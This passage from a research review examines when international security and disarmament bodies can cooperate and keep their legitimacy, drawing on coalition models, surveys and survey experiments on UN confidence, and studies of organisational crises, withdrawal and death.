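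In Barrett's model, nearly universal cooperation can last, but only when it achieves little. Suppose each contribution costs the contributor 149 and gives every state 1. It then takes 150 contributors to make the effort worthwhile, and all 150 will stay because the agreement collapses if one leaves, but each has a net gain of only 1. Barrett also shows that cheating does not cause this limit, since it remains when he assumes that every signatory keeps its promises.

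Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it has achieved a great deal. Barrett explains this partly by how much industrial countries gained from a ban, which was enough that each would have wanted one even if it acted alone. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, which makes free riding costly. Security bodies could in principle use similar penalties, but these would be hard to impose on a major economy.

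Other researchers have questioned how general the result is. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus that stable coalitions are small rests on examples with particular mathematical forms. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental agreements have 25 member countries on average and that more than three quarters have over five. These figures are consistent with Barrett's result, because many members may have promised little beyond what they would have done anyway. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* offers another explanation for large agreements, which is that a coalition that starts small can grow large if signatories cooperate only partly. Its model has a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and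 broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

The more serious limitation for security is that the states in Barrett's model are identical, so any four are enough. The model fits the funding of a shared monitoring network better than nuclear disarmament, which depends heavily on which states take part.

### Goals that one defector can defeat

In Barrett's example, four contributors out of 193 still achieve something. For some other goals, a small coalition achieves nothing unless it includes every state that could prevent success. A disease that survives in one country can spread back to the rest, and a weapon has not been eliminated if one government keeps it.

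Suppose a state loses 10 by showing restraint, and every state gains 12 if all the capable states show restraint but nothing otherwise. A state that expects the others to show restraint has no temptation to free ride, because it gains 2 overall by joining them and nothing by defecting. Its risk is losing 10 because another state defects. It will therefore take part only if it thinks the chance that all the others will is at least 10 in 12, or about 83%. If it gives each of the others an independent 98% chance of taking part, it will be confident enough with nine other capable states but not with ten. Agreement therefore becomes harder as the number of capable states grows, but that number may be far smaller than the membership.

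Course slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on Barrett's later work list the eradication of smallpox and the Montreal Protocol as two successes, and note that states find it easier to coordinate than to enforce voluntary cooperation. Smallpox suited coordination because countries had little to gain from keeping the disease. Disarmament is harder because a state that secretly kept the only nuclear arsenal would have enormous power over the others, so it might defect even if it were sure that they would disarm. If the example above included a prize of 20 for the lone defector, trust would no longer be enough. The others must be able to detect a violation and respond before the violator benefits.

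Both kinds of goal can apply to the same weapon. If the United States and Russia each destroyed half their warheads, the world's arsenal would shrink a great deal whatever the other seven nuclear-armed states did. Abolition would require all nine to disarm and every state that could build a weapon later to refrain from doing so.

### Whether broad agreements are shallow

An inclusive body may be able to reach agreement only by asking very little of its members. Some scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

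In one example of the link between a treaty's depth and its enforcement, two states would each set tariffs of 100% if they did not cooperate. To deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, each must threaten to punish the other for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to punish forever supports a cut of only about 37%. This limit applies with just two states, so a treaty can be shallow without having many members.

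Their separate argument about breadth uses the example of the Mediterranean Plan, an environmental programme that "achieved consensus by eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping" (quoted in Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013, *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*). In a later model by the same three authors, states vote on a single policy for all members. Suppose eleven states are ranked from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all of them vote by simple majority, the sixth state's preference prevails. If only the five most willing join, the third state's preference prevails, and the treaty is deeper. They concluded that an organisation should start small and admit other states as they become more willing.

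Gilligan (2004) objects in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this result comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. In his model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member. Four states each want to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth wants to emit 2, so without a treaty they emit 6 in total. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to 3.465. One that also includes the fifth reduces it to 2.182, even though the fifth state still emits 1.34. The trade-off disappears because the fifth state's cut benefits the others, and the proposer can ask most of them for larger cuts in return.

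Gilligan finds the trade-off where states must share one policy, as with Europe's single currency. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, by contrast, had 23 founding members and readily accepted protectionist India, and each member kept its own tariff rates. Security agreements can likewise set different weapons ceilings for different states, but a complete ban sets the same limit of zero for everyone, so the trade-off may return. Unequal limits, such as the NPT's, also draw charges of injustice.

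However, Gilligan's model does not show that a large consensus body will succeed. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, so no state can free ride by refusing. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. In his example, the fifth state would be slightly better off if the others made a treaty without it. The proposer also knows exactly what each state will accept, so everyone agrees in the first round. Real diplomats have to find this out, which is much of the difficulty of a large negotiation.

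Evidence from real treaties partly supports each side. Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental agreements and found that fewer countries ratified those with specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance increased participation substantially, which fits the argument about side payments. But their data cover only concluded treaties. As they recognise, the hardest problems may never have reached that stage, and the data cannot be used to estimate how often wide membership prevented a treaty.

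In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups have more varied preferences when they make their initial trade agreement, which discourages deep commitments. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London model states as choosing breadth and depth together. A broad, shallow agreement may therefore reflect what its founders wanted rather than an effect of having many members.

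### The case for small-group cooperation and its costs

Small-group cooperation is most attractive when a few states control most of the problem. A small group has fewer objections to resolve and can tailor the terms to its members. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that offering every state the same agreement is wasteful, because some would have complied for less. Separate bilateral deals avoid this waste but require much more negotiation. A group of five needs at most ten such deals, whereas 193 states could need 18,528.

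The excluded states may still have to live with the results, though they have not consented to the terms, and the members may protect themselves in ways that harm everyone else. Even a group that solves the problem has little procedural legitimacy with outsiders, and if Brewer's supposition about larger memberships is right, its approval would carry less weight. This objection is weaker when the group restrains only its own members. For example, few small states would complain that they had no vote on an agreement between the United States and Russia to destroy warheads.

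Outsiders may also refuse to join later. In Barrett's example, a fifth state would give up 7 by joining. Others may object to rules they had no part in writing, even if they would have accepted the same rules from an open conference. The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. It overcame the reluctance of most other states with a fund for developing countries and trade restrictions. A group that could not offer money or close its market to outsiders would find it harder to bring them in.

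Adding members later matters most when the capability is spreading to more states. A pact among the only three states able to build a weapon may work well for ten years, then fail when a fourth learns to build one. Proposals to leave AI risk to a few leading countries have the same problem.

### Numbers or great-power conflict

One test of which obstacle a body faces is whether the indispensable states would reach and keep an agreement if they met alone. If they would, the problem is the larger body's size or its consensus rule. This is most likely when the disputes holding up the text involve states whose cooperation is not essential, every member has to accept the same obligation, and nobody can pay or outvote the objectors. Majority voting or a smaller group could then produce results, provided the objectors cannot defeat the goal from outside.

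If the indispensable states would not agree even when meeting alone, the obstacle is the conflict between them. A smaller meeting may help them bargain more frankly, but it cannot create terms that they all prefer to no agreement. Where many states could each defeat the goal, wide membership and conflict among the indispensable states overlap as explanations, because every one of those states is indispensable and a small group would have to leave some out.

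The NPT has both problems. A different decision rule might have allowed a final document in 2026 despite the dispute between Iran and the United States, but it would not have produced a successor to New START, which required only two governments to agree.

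## Surveys and survey experiments

Surveys can measure what people think of a body after it fails, which formal models can't tell us. Pollsters have mostly asked citizens, and mostly about the UN as a whole, so their figures are only indirect evidence about the parts of the UN that deal with war and weapons.

### Opinion of the UN in 2025 and 2026

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 45,658 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026. Across these countries, a median of 55% had a favourable opinion of the UN and 37% had an unfavourable one (*Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably*, 2026). Favourable opinion ranged from 74% in Sweden to 18% in Israel. In India, 41% offered no opinion.

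The median a year earlier was 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *United Nations seen favorably by many across 25 countries* (2025). The two published medians cover different sets of countries, so comparing them is a poor way to measure change. But Pew surveyed all 25 of the earlier countries again in 2026, and the median for those 25 alone also comes to 55%. Opinion worsened significantly in six of them (Nigeria, South Korea, Australia, South Africa, France and the United States) and improved in none. South Korea's 61% was the lowest since Pew began asking there in 2007.

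A fall over one year is weak evidence of erosion, however, because opinion had risen the year before. In Nigeria, favourable opinion rose from about 69% in 2024 to 80% in 2025, then fell to 63% in 2026. In the United States, it rose from 52% to 57%, then fell to 54% over the same period. Beliefs about an organisation's right to exercise authority probably do not change that quickly, so some of this movement must reflect something more superficial.

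Over a longer period, the figures loosely fit the idea that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza damaged the UN's standing. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans whether their country benefits from UN membership. The share who thought it benefited at least a fair amount was 67% in spring 2021, 66% in spring 2022 (just after Russia invaded Ukraine), 60% in spring 2024 (during the war in Gaza) and 63% in 2025. In France, favourable opinion of the UN fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. But Pew notes that ratings in some countries were relatively high in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, so comparisons with those years may exaggerate the damage.

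In the 2026 survey, people on both sides of the war in Gaza have the lowest opinions of the UN, with 79% of Israelis and 69% of people in the West Bank and East Jerusalem viewing it unfavourably. In 2025, 16% of Israelis viewed the UN favourably, the lowest share in surveys going back to 2007, according to Pew Research Center's *8 in 10 Israelis view United Nations unfavorably*. An Israeli who thinks the UN is biased against Israel and a Palestinian who thinks it abandoned Gaza would give the same answer, but only the Palestinian would be objecting to a failure to provide security. Within Israel, 87% of Jews and 50% of Arabs view the UN unfavourably.

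### Judgements of performance and general trust

Even a clear and lasting fall in confidence would not show that people were judging the UN by its results. In the United States in 2026, 76% of liberals and 35% of conservatives viewed it favourably. The UN's record was the same for both groups, so the 41-point gap must come largely from differences in what they value, what they have heard and what they think of international cooperation. Domestic politics may matter too. Between 2024 and 2025, favourable opinion rose by six points among Democrats and did not change among Republicans. Pew carried out the 2025 survey in March, soon after the Trump administration withdrew from the UN Human Rights Council, and some Democrats may have been reacting to their own government.

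Age differences are just as hard to interpret. In Italy, 76% of adults under 35 view the UN favourably, compared with 53% of those aged 50 and over, and Pew finds a similar pattern in many countries. Older people may think less of the UN because they remember more wars that it failed to prevent, or younger people may be more favourable towards international cooperation.

Some people also find international organisations useful without viewing the UN favourably. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Support Working through United Nations* reports that in 2025, 76% of Americans thought taking part in such organisations was an effective way to achieve US foreign policy goals, while only 57% viewed the UN favourably. A person can think that taking part is effective without believing that any international body has a right to tell the United States what to do.

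General trust in politics is probably the biggest complication. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2020) uses the World Values Survey, an international series of polls, to compare confidence in different kinds of organisation. Across the 52 countries in the comparison, average confidence in the national government was only 0.063 points higher than in the UN, on a scale from 0 to 3. Similar averages do not prove that the same people trust both, but *The social legitimacy of international organisations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2015) found that people extend their confidence in national institutions to the UN. Dellmuth and Tallberg later linked this to social trust, the belief that most other people can be trusted.

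If people judge the UN partly by their own government, a corruption scandal at home could lower their confidence in the UN even if the UN had done nothing wrong. Well-functioning national institutions could also sustain people's confidence in the UN after it had failed seriously. Only the difference between the trends in confidence in the UN and in national governments is possible evidence about the UN itself.

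The 2015 study also found that people's view of the UN's performance mattered to their confidence in it. But people who already have confidence in the UN may rate its work more generously, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which causes the other. Statisticians can adjust for general trust if the pollster asked about it, but not for influences that nobody measured.

### Six messages about three bodies

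Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning what each respondent read. They also thought the usual contrast between procedure and performance was too crude. Both a body's procedure and its performance can be democratic, technocratic (efficient and based on expertise) or fair, which gives six qualities that might make people regard the body as legitimate.

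The polling company YouGov interviewed 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. Most read one sentence about an organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. Because participants were assigned at random, differences in general trust or ideology should not account for the results.

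Respondents did this for the UN's work on military conflicts, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The sentences on military conflicts named only the UN, and the question that followed asked about confidence in the UN, but Dellmuth and colleagues took these sentences to refer implicitly to the Security Council. The table gives each sentence's effect in points on the 0-to-10 scale. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

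| What respondents read | All three together | UN on military conflicts | IMF on financial crises | UN on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds its meetings in public (democratic procedure) | 0.425* | 0.345* | 0.533* | 0.070 |
| It responds on time (technocratic procedure) | 0.460* | 0.317 | 0.458* | 0.293 |
| All countries have an equal say (fair procedure) | 0.256* | 0.164 | 0.199 | 0.075 |
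| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries (democratic performance) | 0.528* | 0.466* | 0.581* | 0.216 |
| Its actions are effective (technocratic performance) | 0.368* | 0.232 | 0.380* | 0.161 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally (fair performance) | 0.383* | 0.286 | 0.344* | 0.202 |

Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that legitimacy depends on both procedure and performance and should not be reduced to either. The combined column supports this conclusion but probably overstates the effects. In every row, the combined figure is about 0.11 higher than the average of the three separate figures. This could happen if the people who read a sentence and the control group contributed different mixes of ratings for the three bodies, so the separate columns are a safer guide.

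In security, telling people that the UN's actions were effective did not clearly raise their confidence in it. The estimate is 0.232 (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.56), so the true effect could be zero or larger than any of the six estimates for security. Only the two sentences about democracy had significant effects, and the one about public meetings barely passed the threshold. These results don't show that people care more about democracy than about effectiveness, because the difference between 0.466, one of the democracy estimates, and 0.232 could be due to chance.

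The result for equal say matters as much here, because equality among members is the main procedural claim of an inclusive body. Equal say had the smallest effect of the six in the combined figures and no significant effect in security. Respondents may not have believed that members had an equal say, since anyone who knew that five countries have a veto in the Security Council would have recognised this as false. The claim that the UN deals effectively with military conflicts may have been equally hard to believe in 2016, when the war in Syria was in its sixth year.

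Dellmuth and colleagues suggest several reasons why the three bodies differ. The IMF has far-reaching authority over countries that borrow from it, so people may hold it to more standards. The Security Council has less authority and the UN climate convention very little. If this is right, citizens may ask little of a disarmament conference that cannot bind anyone, and failure might damage its legitimacy less than it would damage a powerful body's. But the explanation rests on only three bodies, and other explanations also fit. People may respond more to information about organisations they know less well, or the recent Paris Agreement may have settled their opinion of climate cooperation. Dellmuth and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence about effectiveness might have had a different effect on opinion of the Council twenty years earlier, after its failures in Rwanda and Bosnia.

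To make the test harder, the researchers used only favourable sentences, since psychologists have found that people react more strongly to bad news. The experiment therefore measures how much confidence a body gains when people hear that it succeeds, which may differ from how much it loses when they hear that it has failed.

*Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) reanalysed the same interviews and added ratings of four regional organisations: the European Union, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Again, only the sentences about democracy significantly raised confidence in the UN's work on conflicts. This does not independently confirm the first result, because the respondents were the same. No sentence had a significant effect on ratings of the regional bodies, but respondents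 in only one country rated each body, so the samples were small.

### Criticism, praise and who delivers it

Citizens are more likely to hear a politician attack or defend an international body than to read a neutral sentence about it. Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, complained in 2018 that the UN "has not prevented any war, it has not prevented any massacre". Other politicians attack procedure, as the Norwegian Jonas Gahr Støre did when he called the G20, a group of large economies, "a grouping without international legitimacy" because its members had appointed themselves.

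Dellmuth and Tallberg tested the effect of such messages in an experiment with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States in January 2015. Respondents read praise or criticism of an international organisation, either for how democratic it was or for how well it solved the problems it faced. The praise or criticism came from most civil society organisations, the respondent's own government, or the international organisation itself. Dellmuth and Tallberg used the twelve resulting messages for the UN, the IMF, the World Trade Organization (WTO), and either the EU or NAFTA. Respondents then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10, as did a control group that had read no message.

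Messages about performance and procedure had almost identical effects. Praise for either raised confidence by 0.240 points. Criticism of procedure lowered it by 0.277, and criticism of performance lowered it by 0.278. This is fairly good evidence that accusing a body of failing at its job can reduce citizens' confidence in it, at least for a few minutes. It does not show whether good procedure makes up for poor performance, because nobody read about both at once.

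Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude that criticism has a stronger effect than praise, but their figures do not establish this. The statistical test they report finds a large difference between −0.277 and +0.240, but it would do so even if the two effects were equally strong, because criticism lowers confidence and praise raises it. The relevant comparison is between the sizes of the effects, 0.277 and 0.240, and the difference of 0.037 is well within sampling error.

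The figures for each speaker, from Dellmuth and Tallberg, suggest a more interesting explanation.

| Speaker | Effect of praise | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society organisations | +0.356 | −0.235 |
| National government | +0.283 | −0.243 |
| The international organisation itself | +0.084 (not significant) | −0.351 |

Praise from civil society or a government had a larger effect than criticism from the same source. Criticism had the larger effect only when organisations spoke about themselves, presumably because people trust an organisation more when it admits faults than when it praises itself. This limits one of the defences that Lenz and Viola describe, in which officials protect a body's standing by stressing its mission. Such campaigns may need outside supporters to deliver the message. Officials are also in an awkward position after a failure, because admitting it could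 reduce confidence in the body more than an outsider's criticism would.

Criticism from civil society and the UN's own admissions reduced confidence in the UN, but criticism from the respondent's government had no significant effect. The article's abstract lists the UN among the bodies whose standing such messages affect less often, while its detailed results and conclusion list it among those affected more often. Across all the bodies, government criticism reduced confidence only among people who identified with a governing party, and its effect grew with their trust in the government. A president who blames the UN for a war may therefore persuade mainly his own supporters. If so, the damage would be limited to part of the public and would depend on who was in office.

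### Weighing voice against results

The erosion argument depends partly on whether good procedure makes up for poor results. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, come closest to testing this. They used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people compare two invented products that differ in several respects. Researchers including Thomas Bernauer and colleagues had already used it to study public support for environmental agreements.

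In May 2019, about 2,000 people in each of Germany and the United States read descriptions of four pairs of unnamed organisations. Each description covered the organisation's power over its members, its purpose, how open its decision-making was, who had a say, who benefited, and how many important problems it solved, with these features set at random. Respondents rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9, and the researchers calculated how much each feature changed the average rating.

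| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.554 | +0.634 |
| Decision-making is public, instead of confidential | +0.457 | +0.457 |
| All countries benefit equally, instead of some more than others | +0.316 | +0.374 |
| It solves most important problems, instead of few | +0.293 | +0.393 |
| It has extensive power over members, instead of limited power | −0.221 | −0.182 |
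| It promotes free trade, instead of ensuring peace and security | −0.177 | −0.401 |

Whether an organisation solved problems mattered in both countries, but less than who had a say. If the effects can be added together, an organisation that solved few problems but gave citizens a say would score about a quarter of a point higher than one that solved most problems but listened only to powerful countries.

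Three features of the experiment make this less reassuring for a failing security body. First, most such bodies give a say to governments, not citizens, and the 2016 experiment found that telling people all countries have an equal say had little effect. Second, "solves few important problems" is a mild description of failure, and someone who has watched a war on television for two years may react differently. Third, the estimates are averages over every combination of features. As Dellmuth and colleagues point out, democratic procedure might no longer add to a body's legitimacy once people learn that the body does not solve problems, and an average would not reveal this.

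The penalty for extensive power creates a dilemma for reformers, because citizens appear to want an effective organisation but some object to the authority that might make it effective. Suppose a body could solve most problems instead of few only if its members gave it extensive power over them. Adding the effect of better results and the penalty for extensive power leaves a gain of 0.07 points in the United States and 0.21 in Germany, much less than the gain from better results alone.

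The body's purpose also affected its ratings. On average, respondents rated bodies that ensure peace and security at least as highly as those with other purposes. Americans gave lower ratings to organisations that fight climate change (by 0.309 points) or promote free trade, and Germans to those that promote free trade or public health. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about most purposes. A security body thus starts with a goal that few people object to. That might protect it when it fails or make people expect more of it, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

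Together, these features had a moderate effect. The least popular design is an organisation that solves few problems, works in secret and listens only to the powerful. Dellmuth and Tallberg predict a rating of about 4.3 in the United States and 4.2 in Germany for this design, compared with about 6 and 5.9 for the most popular one. Even the lower ratings are only a little below 5, the middle of the scale. People may be reluctant to give an extreme rating to an organisation they have just read about, but these results don't suggest that confidence collapses when an organisation performs poorly.

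These ratings may be a better guide to a new body, such as a UN forum on AI, than to the UN itself. Few people would already have an opinion of the forum, so what they first heard about its membership and openness could influence them more.

Two other studies examined decision rules. In an experiment on environmental cooperation that Dellmuth and Tallberg describe, Brilé Anderson, Bernauer and Aya Kachi found that introducing majority voting among states, or putting international decisions into effect automatically, did not significantly change how legitimate people thought the arrangement was. Tana Johnson, whose work Dellmuth and colleagues summarise, found that organisations lose legitimacy if they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. Together the studies suggest that citizens object more to privileges for particular countries than to losing their own country's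 power to block decisions. If that applied to security, a body that replaced its consensus rule with majority voting would lose little public support. But states are more protective of their right to refuse on weapons than on pollution, and their citizens may be too.

### From citizens' answers to legitimacy among governments

All these experiments use "confidence" to measure legitimacy. Dellmuth and Tallberg defend this choice by arguing that confidence captures general faith in an institution, independent of satisfaction with particular decisions. Respondents may understand the word differently. Someone might have no confidence that the UN will stop a war and still believe that only the UN has the right to authorise the use of force. After news of another failure, that person would report less confidence but still hold that belief. To the extent that respondents think this way, the experiments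 overstate how much poor performance damages legitimacy.

How long the effects last is also unknown, because respondents rated each organisation immediately after reading about it. Dellmuth and colleagues think that the experiment probably understates the influence of real information, because people outside it hear the same message repeatedly. That is plausible for a long war in the news every day, but people also hear opposing messages and forget much of what they read. For ethical reasons, the researchers in the 2015 experiment told respondents that the messages were statements and not facts, which may also have weakened their effect.

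The more serious gap is that neither Russia nor China is among the countries in any of the experiments, or among the 37 in Pew's 2026 survey. Both countries' cooperation is indispensable to nuclear disarmament and to most action by the Security Council. Dellmuth and Tallberg chose democracies for their experiment partly because legitimacy may mean something different to people under authoritarian rule. It is also unclear how much public opinion in Russia or China would influence the government.

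Citizens' opinions can affect what democratic governments do. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite Britain's vote to leave the EU and argue that low public confidence makes it harder for a body to win support for ambitious policies and secure compliance. But the EU affects daily life, and Britain held a referendum on membership, which no government is likely to do for a disarmament conference. Officials and ministers decide whether to take most security forums seriously, and the public may not notice.

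Tallberg and colleagues found that leaders across politics and society view international bodies more favourably than citizens do, and officials probably start from a similar view. Polls of the public may therefore understate a body's standing with the people who run foreign policy, and they do not show how those people react to failure. Better-informed people might react more, because they understand what went wrong, or less, because their opinions are firmer. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that education and frequent discussion of politics did not change the effect of their messages. But this may not hold for diplomats, who know far more than an educated voter about the negotiations they take part in and also have instructions to follow.

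## Comparisons across many organisations

Records of budgets, memberships and decisions go back decades, so researchers can compare many organisations to see whether governments stop funding an organisation, leave it or stop using it after it fails. They assess legitimacy from what people said and did in public.

### How to detect a crisis

Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, in *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), examined 32 international organisations, about a tenth of all that exist, from 1985 to 2020. Half are global and half regional, and they range from the European Union to a fisheries organisation for the north-west Atlantic. The researchers searched English-language reports by international news agencies for people accusing, blaming or criticising an organisation, and for protests against it, and found more than 6,000 articles.

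For each organisation, they excluded years with fewer than three articles and ranked the rest by elite criticism and, separately, by mass protest. They then repeated both rankings after adjusting for how much news coverage the organisation received. A year counted as a crisis year if it fell in the top quarter of any of the four rankings.

By this measure, 22 organisations had a total of 109 crisis years, including 15 for the EU and 12 for NATO. The other ten had none. Counting only the top tenth of years reduced the total to 67. The number of organisations in crisis did not rise steadily over time. It was ten in 2001, zero in 2014 and 2015, and seven in 2017.

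Because the threshold is relative, any organisation that attracts regular criticism will have some crisis years, even if the criticism is mild. The method can identify an organisation's worst years but cannot show whether its legitimacy was ever in serious danger. The critics' motives are also uncertain. Governments made 59% of the challenges over the whole period and 73.5% from 2015 to 2020, and a head of government who attacks an international organisation may be speaking mainly to voters at home.

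### Whether poor performance leads to a crisis

Sommerer and colleagues did not try to explain why crises happen. Their count of challenges also combines complaints about failure with complaints about action. In 1999 a former Eritrean foreign minister criticised the Organisation of African Unity for being unable to resolve the conflict in the Horn of Africa. In 2004 more than 100,000 people joined a state-organised protest in Sudan against a Security Council resolution that threatened penalties over the violence in Darfur. The count includes both events, although the protesters in Sudan objected to the UN doing too much.

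The highest count for any organisation in a single year was 573 articles criticising NATO in 1999, when it was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. NATO was criticised for using force, as the UN was for its intervention in Korea. A disarmament conference that produces nothing is unlikely to cause such an outcry, so its lack of crisis years would not show that people are satisfied with it.

The UN climate convention drew little criticism, except around the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. Critics mostly blamed polluting industries and governments with weak climate policies. This supports Aron's view that the fault lies with states, and suggests that at least some audiences share it. It also means that a low count of criticisms can hide widespread anger about the problem an organisation was created to solve.

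Performance is just as hard to measure. Magnus Lundgren and colleagues, in *When Are International Organizations Responsive to Policy Problems?* (2023), studied how eight organisations responded to armed conflict between 1980 and 2015 and found that they took more decisions about more severe conflicts. A security body may therefore take the most decisions when it is failing worst, since a war that kills many people also produces many resolutions. The same war may also provoke criticism, so a researcher who measured performance by counting decisions might wrongly conclude that good performance causes criticism.

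Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *How do international organizations survive legitimacy crises?* offers a theory of why performance should matter to governments. She argues that member states judge an organisation by whether it achieves its objectives and whether it shares costs and benefits fairly enough that no state is clearly worse off than it would be without the organisation. In her account, a crisis comes from deep and lasting dissatisfaction on either count, not from a single bad decision.

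Her cases mostly concern fairness. After decolonisation, new states and former colonial powers argued over who benefited from the organisations they shared. The Commission for Technical Cooperation in Africa South of the Sahara did not survive, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did, by adopting a health agenda focused on development while presenting itself to rich countries as friendly to business. These cases show that governments can abandon an organisation they consider unfair. They are weaker evidence about whether governments would abandon one that treats its members equally but does not reach its goal.

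### What follows a crisis

Most theorists expect a crisis to weaken an organisation. Sommerer and colleagues add that it can prompt officials and supporters to reform the organisation or give it more resources. They tested both ideas with three measures of what they call the capacity to rule: budget and staff, formal powers, and the number of decisions adopted. Formal powers covered majority voting, authority delegated to bodies such as the secretariat, and the range of policy areas.

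The table counts all the major changes they recorded, whether or not a crisis came first. The last column gives one link they found for each measure.

| Measure | Major falls | Major rises | Link with crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget or staff | 89 | 173 | Falls were more likely when most critics were not governments |
| Formal powers | 11 | 61 | Rises were more likely when governments and others both joined the criticism |
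| Decisions adopted | 102 | 103 | Falls were more likely within two years when most critics were governments |

Crises had no significant effect on any of the three measures when they were all treated alike. Effects appeared only when crises were divided by who was complaining and what kind of organisation was under attack. This division produced 33 significant results in which crises strengthened an organisation and 29 in which they weakened it.

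Even these mixed results may overstate the effects. The analysis involved about 700 estimates, covering every type of crisis, time lag and definition of a major change. To count, an estimate had to be significant at the 10% level and point in the expected direction. If crises had no effect, about 35 estimates would still meet both conditions by chance. The estimates overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many of the 62 results could be noise.

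The link between criticism from governments and fewer decisions is the most relevant to security. Two examples are the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) after 2005 and the International Criminal Court after 2013. Members that have lost faith in an organisation may well stop agreeing to its decisions. But a quarrel among members could also cause both the criticism and the deadlock, even if no member had changed its view of the organisation's right to act.

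Budgets seem to be a poor sign of erosion. The WTO's budget kept growing despite crises in 1998–99 and 2001–05. Between 1996 and 2019, it rose from about 121 million to 197 million Swiss francs and the staff grew from 513 to 627, while the organisation's main round of trade negotiations stalled. Sommerer and colleagues also did not adjust budgets for inflation, so they would have recorded a 1% increase as growth even if prices rose by 3% and the organisation could afford less.

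The researchers found some evidence of forum shifting in their case studies. Some members of the UN climate convention created alternative institutions in response to its crises. Large regional trade agreements also multiplied outside the WTO, but the researchers attribute this to deadlock among countries that wanted different things.

Of the 16 organisations in the sample with a specific task, only NATO and the OSCE work mainly on security, and none is a disarmament conference. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since an organisation that loses staff or powers may perform worse and then attract more criticism. The researchers looked for changes one to four years after a crisis, which helps establish the order of events but does not rule out a longer decline that began before the crisis.

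### Which organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 international organisations created between 1815 and 2015, of which 218 (39%) no longer existed. Not all of them had failed, since some closed when their founding treaties expired. Others ended because their members went to war. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which extends the data to 2016, identifies external shocks as a leading factor in these closures. If a war destroys an organisation, its members may have considered it legitimate until the war began.

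Large organisations rarely die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 cases since 1815. The usual explanation is that they are hard to replace, because governments would have to negotiate new rules and rebuild the staff and expertise they already have. Governments might therefore keep an organisation they no longer respect.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with large and varied memberships are more likely to survive. One reason may be that they can lose several members without much harm. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of its members that leave. Three departures would remove 60% of a five-member organisation but under 2% of one with 193 members.

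Large secretariats, rather than wide membership, may be what protects these organisations. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra asked why some organisations live longer than others. They began with more than 70 organisations that existed between 1815 and 2015, and tested whether flexible rules and size helped them resist outside pressure. They concluded that a large secretariat made the clearest difference. Organisations with many members often have many staff too, so researchers who ignore staff numbers could wrongly attribute the secretariat's protection to wide membership.

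In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members and when others had already left. Nationalism was not the main cause. A government can therefore leave because it is outnumbered, even if the organisation is doing what most of its members want.

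The departure of a region's most powerful state is associated with an organisation's survival, even though that state might seem the most dangerous member to lose. Many of these states later return, often after reforms, which suggests that some used withdrawal as a bargaining tactic. A powerful state may also be more willing to leave a robust organisation, knowing that it will still exist if the state wants to return, so the association does not mean that losing such a member makes an organisation stronger.

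### Survivors that do little

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray sorted international economic organisations into those making progress, those that had died, and "zombies", which still operated but achieved little. Only about half were making progress. She attributed much of the difference to whether an organisation could attract capable staff and give them enough independence to do their work.

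Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objects that studies like Gray's cover only a small segment of organisations and cannot explain in general why organisations die. For the same reason, security bodies may not have the same proportion of zombies as economic organisations, although the Conference on Disarmament may be one. Progress is also easier to judge in trade, where members can count the tariffs they have removed, than in preventing war.

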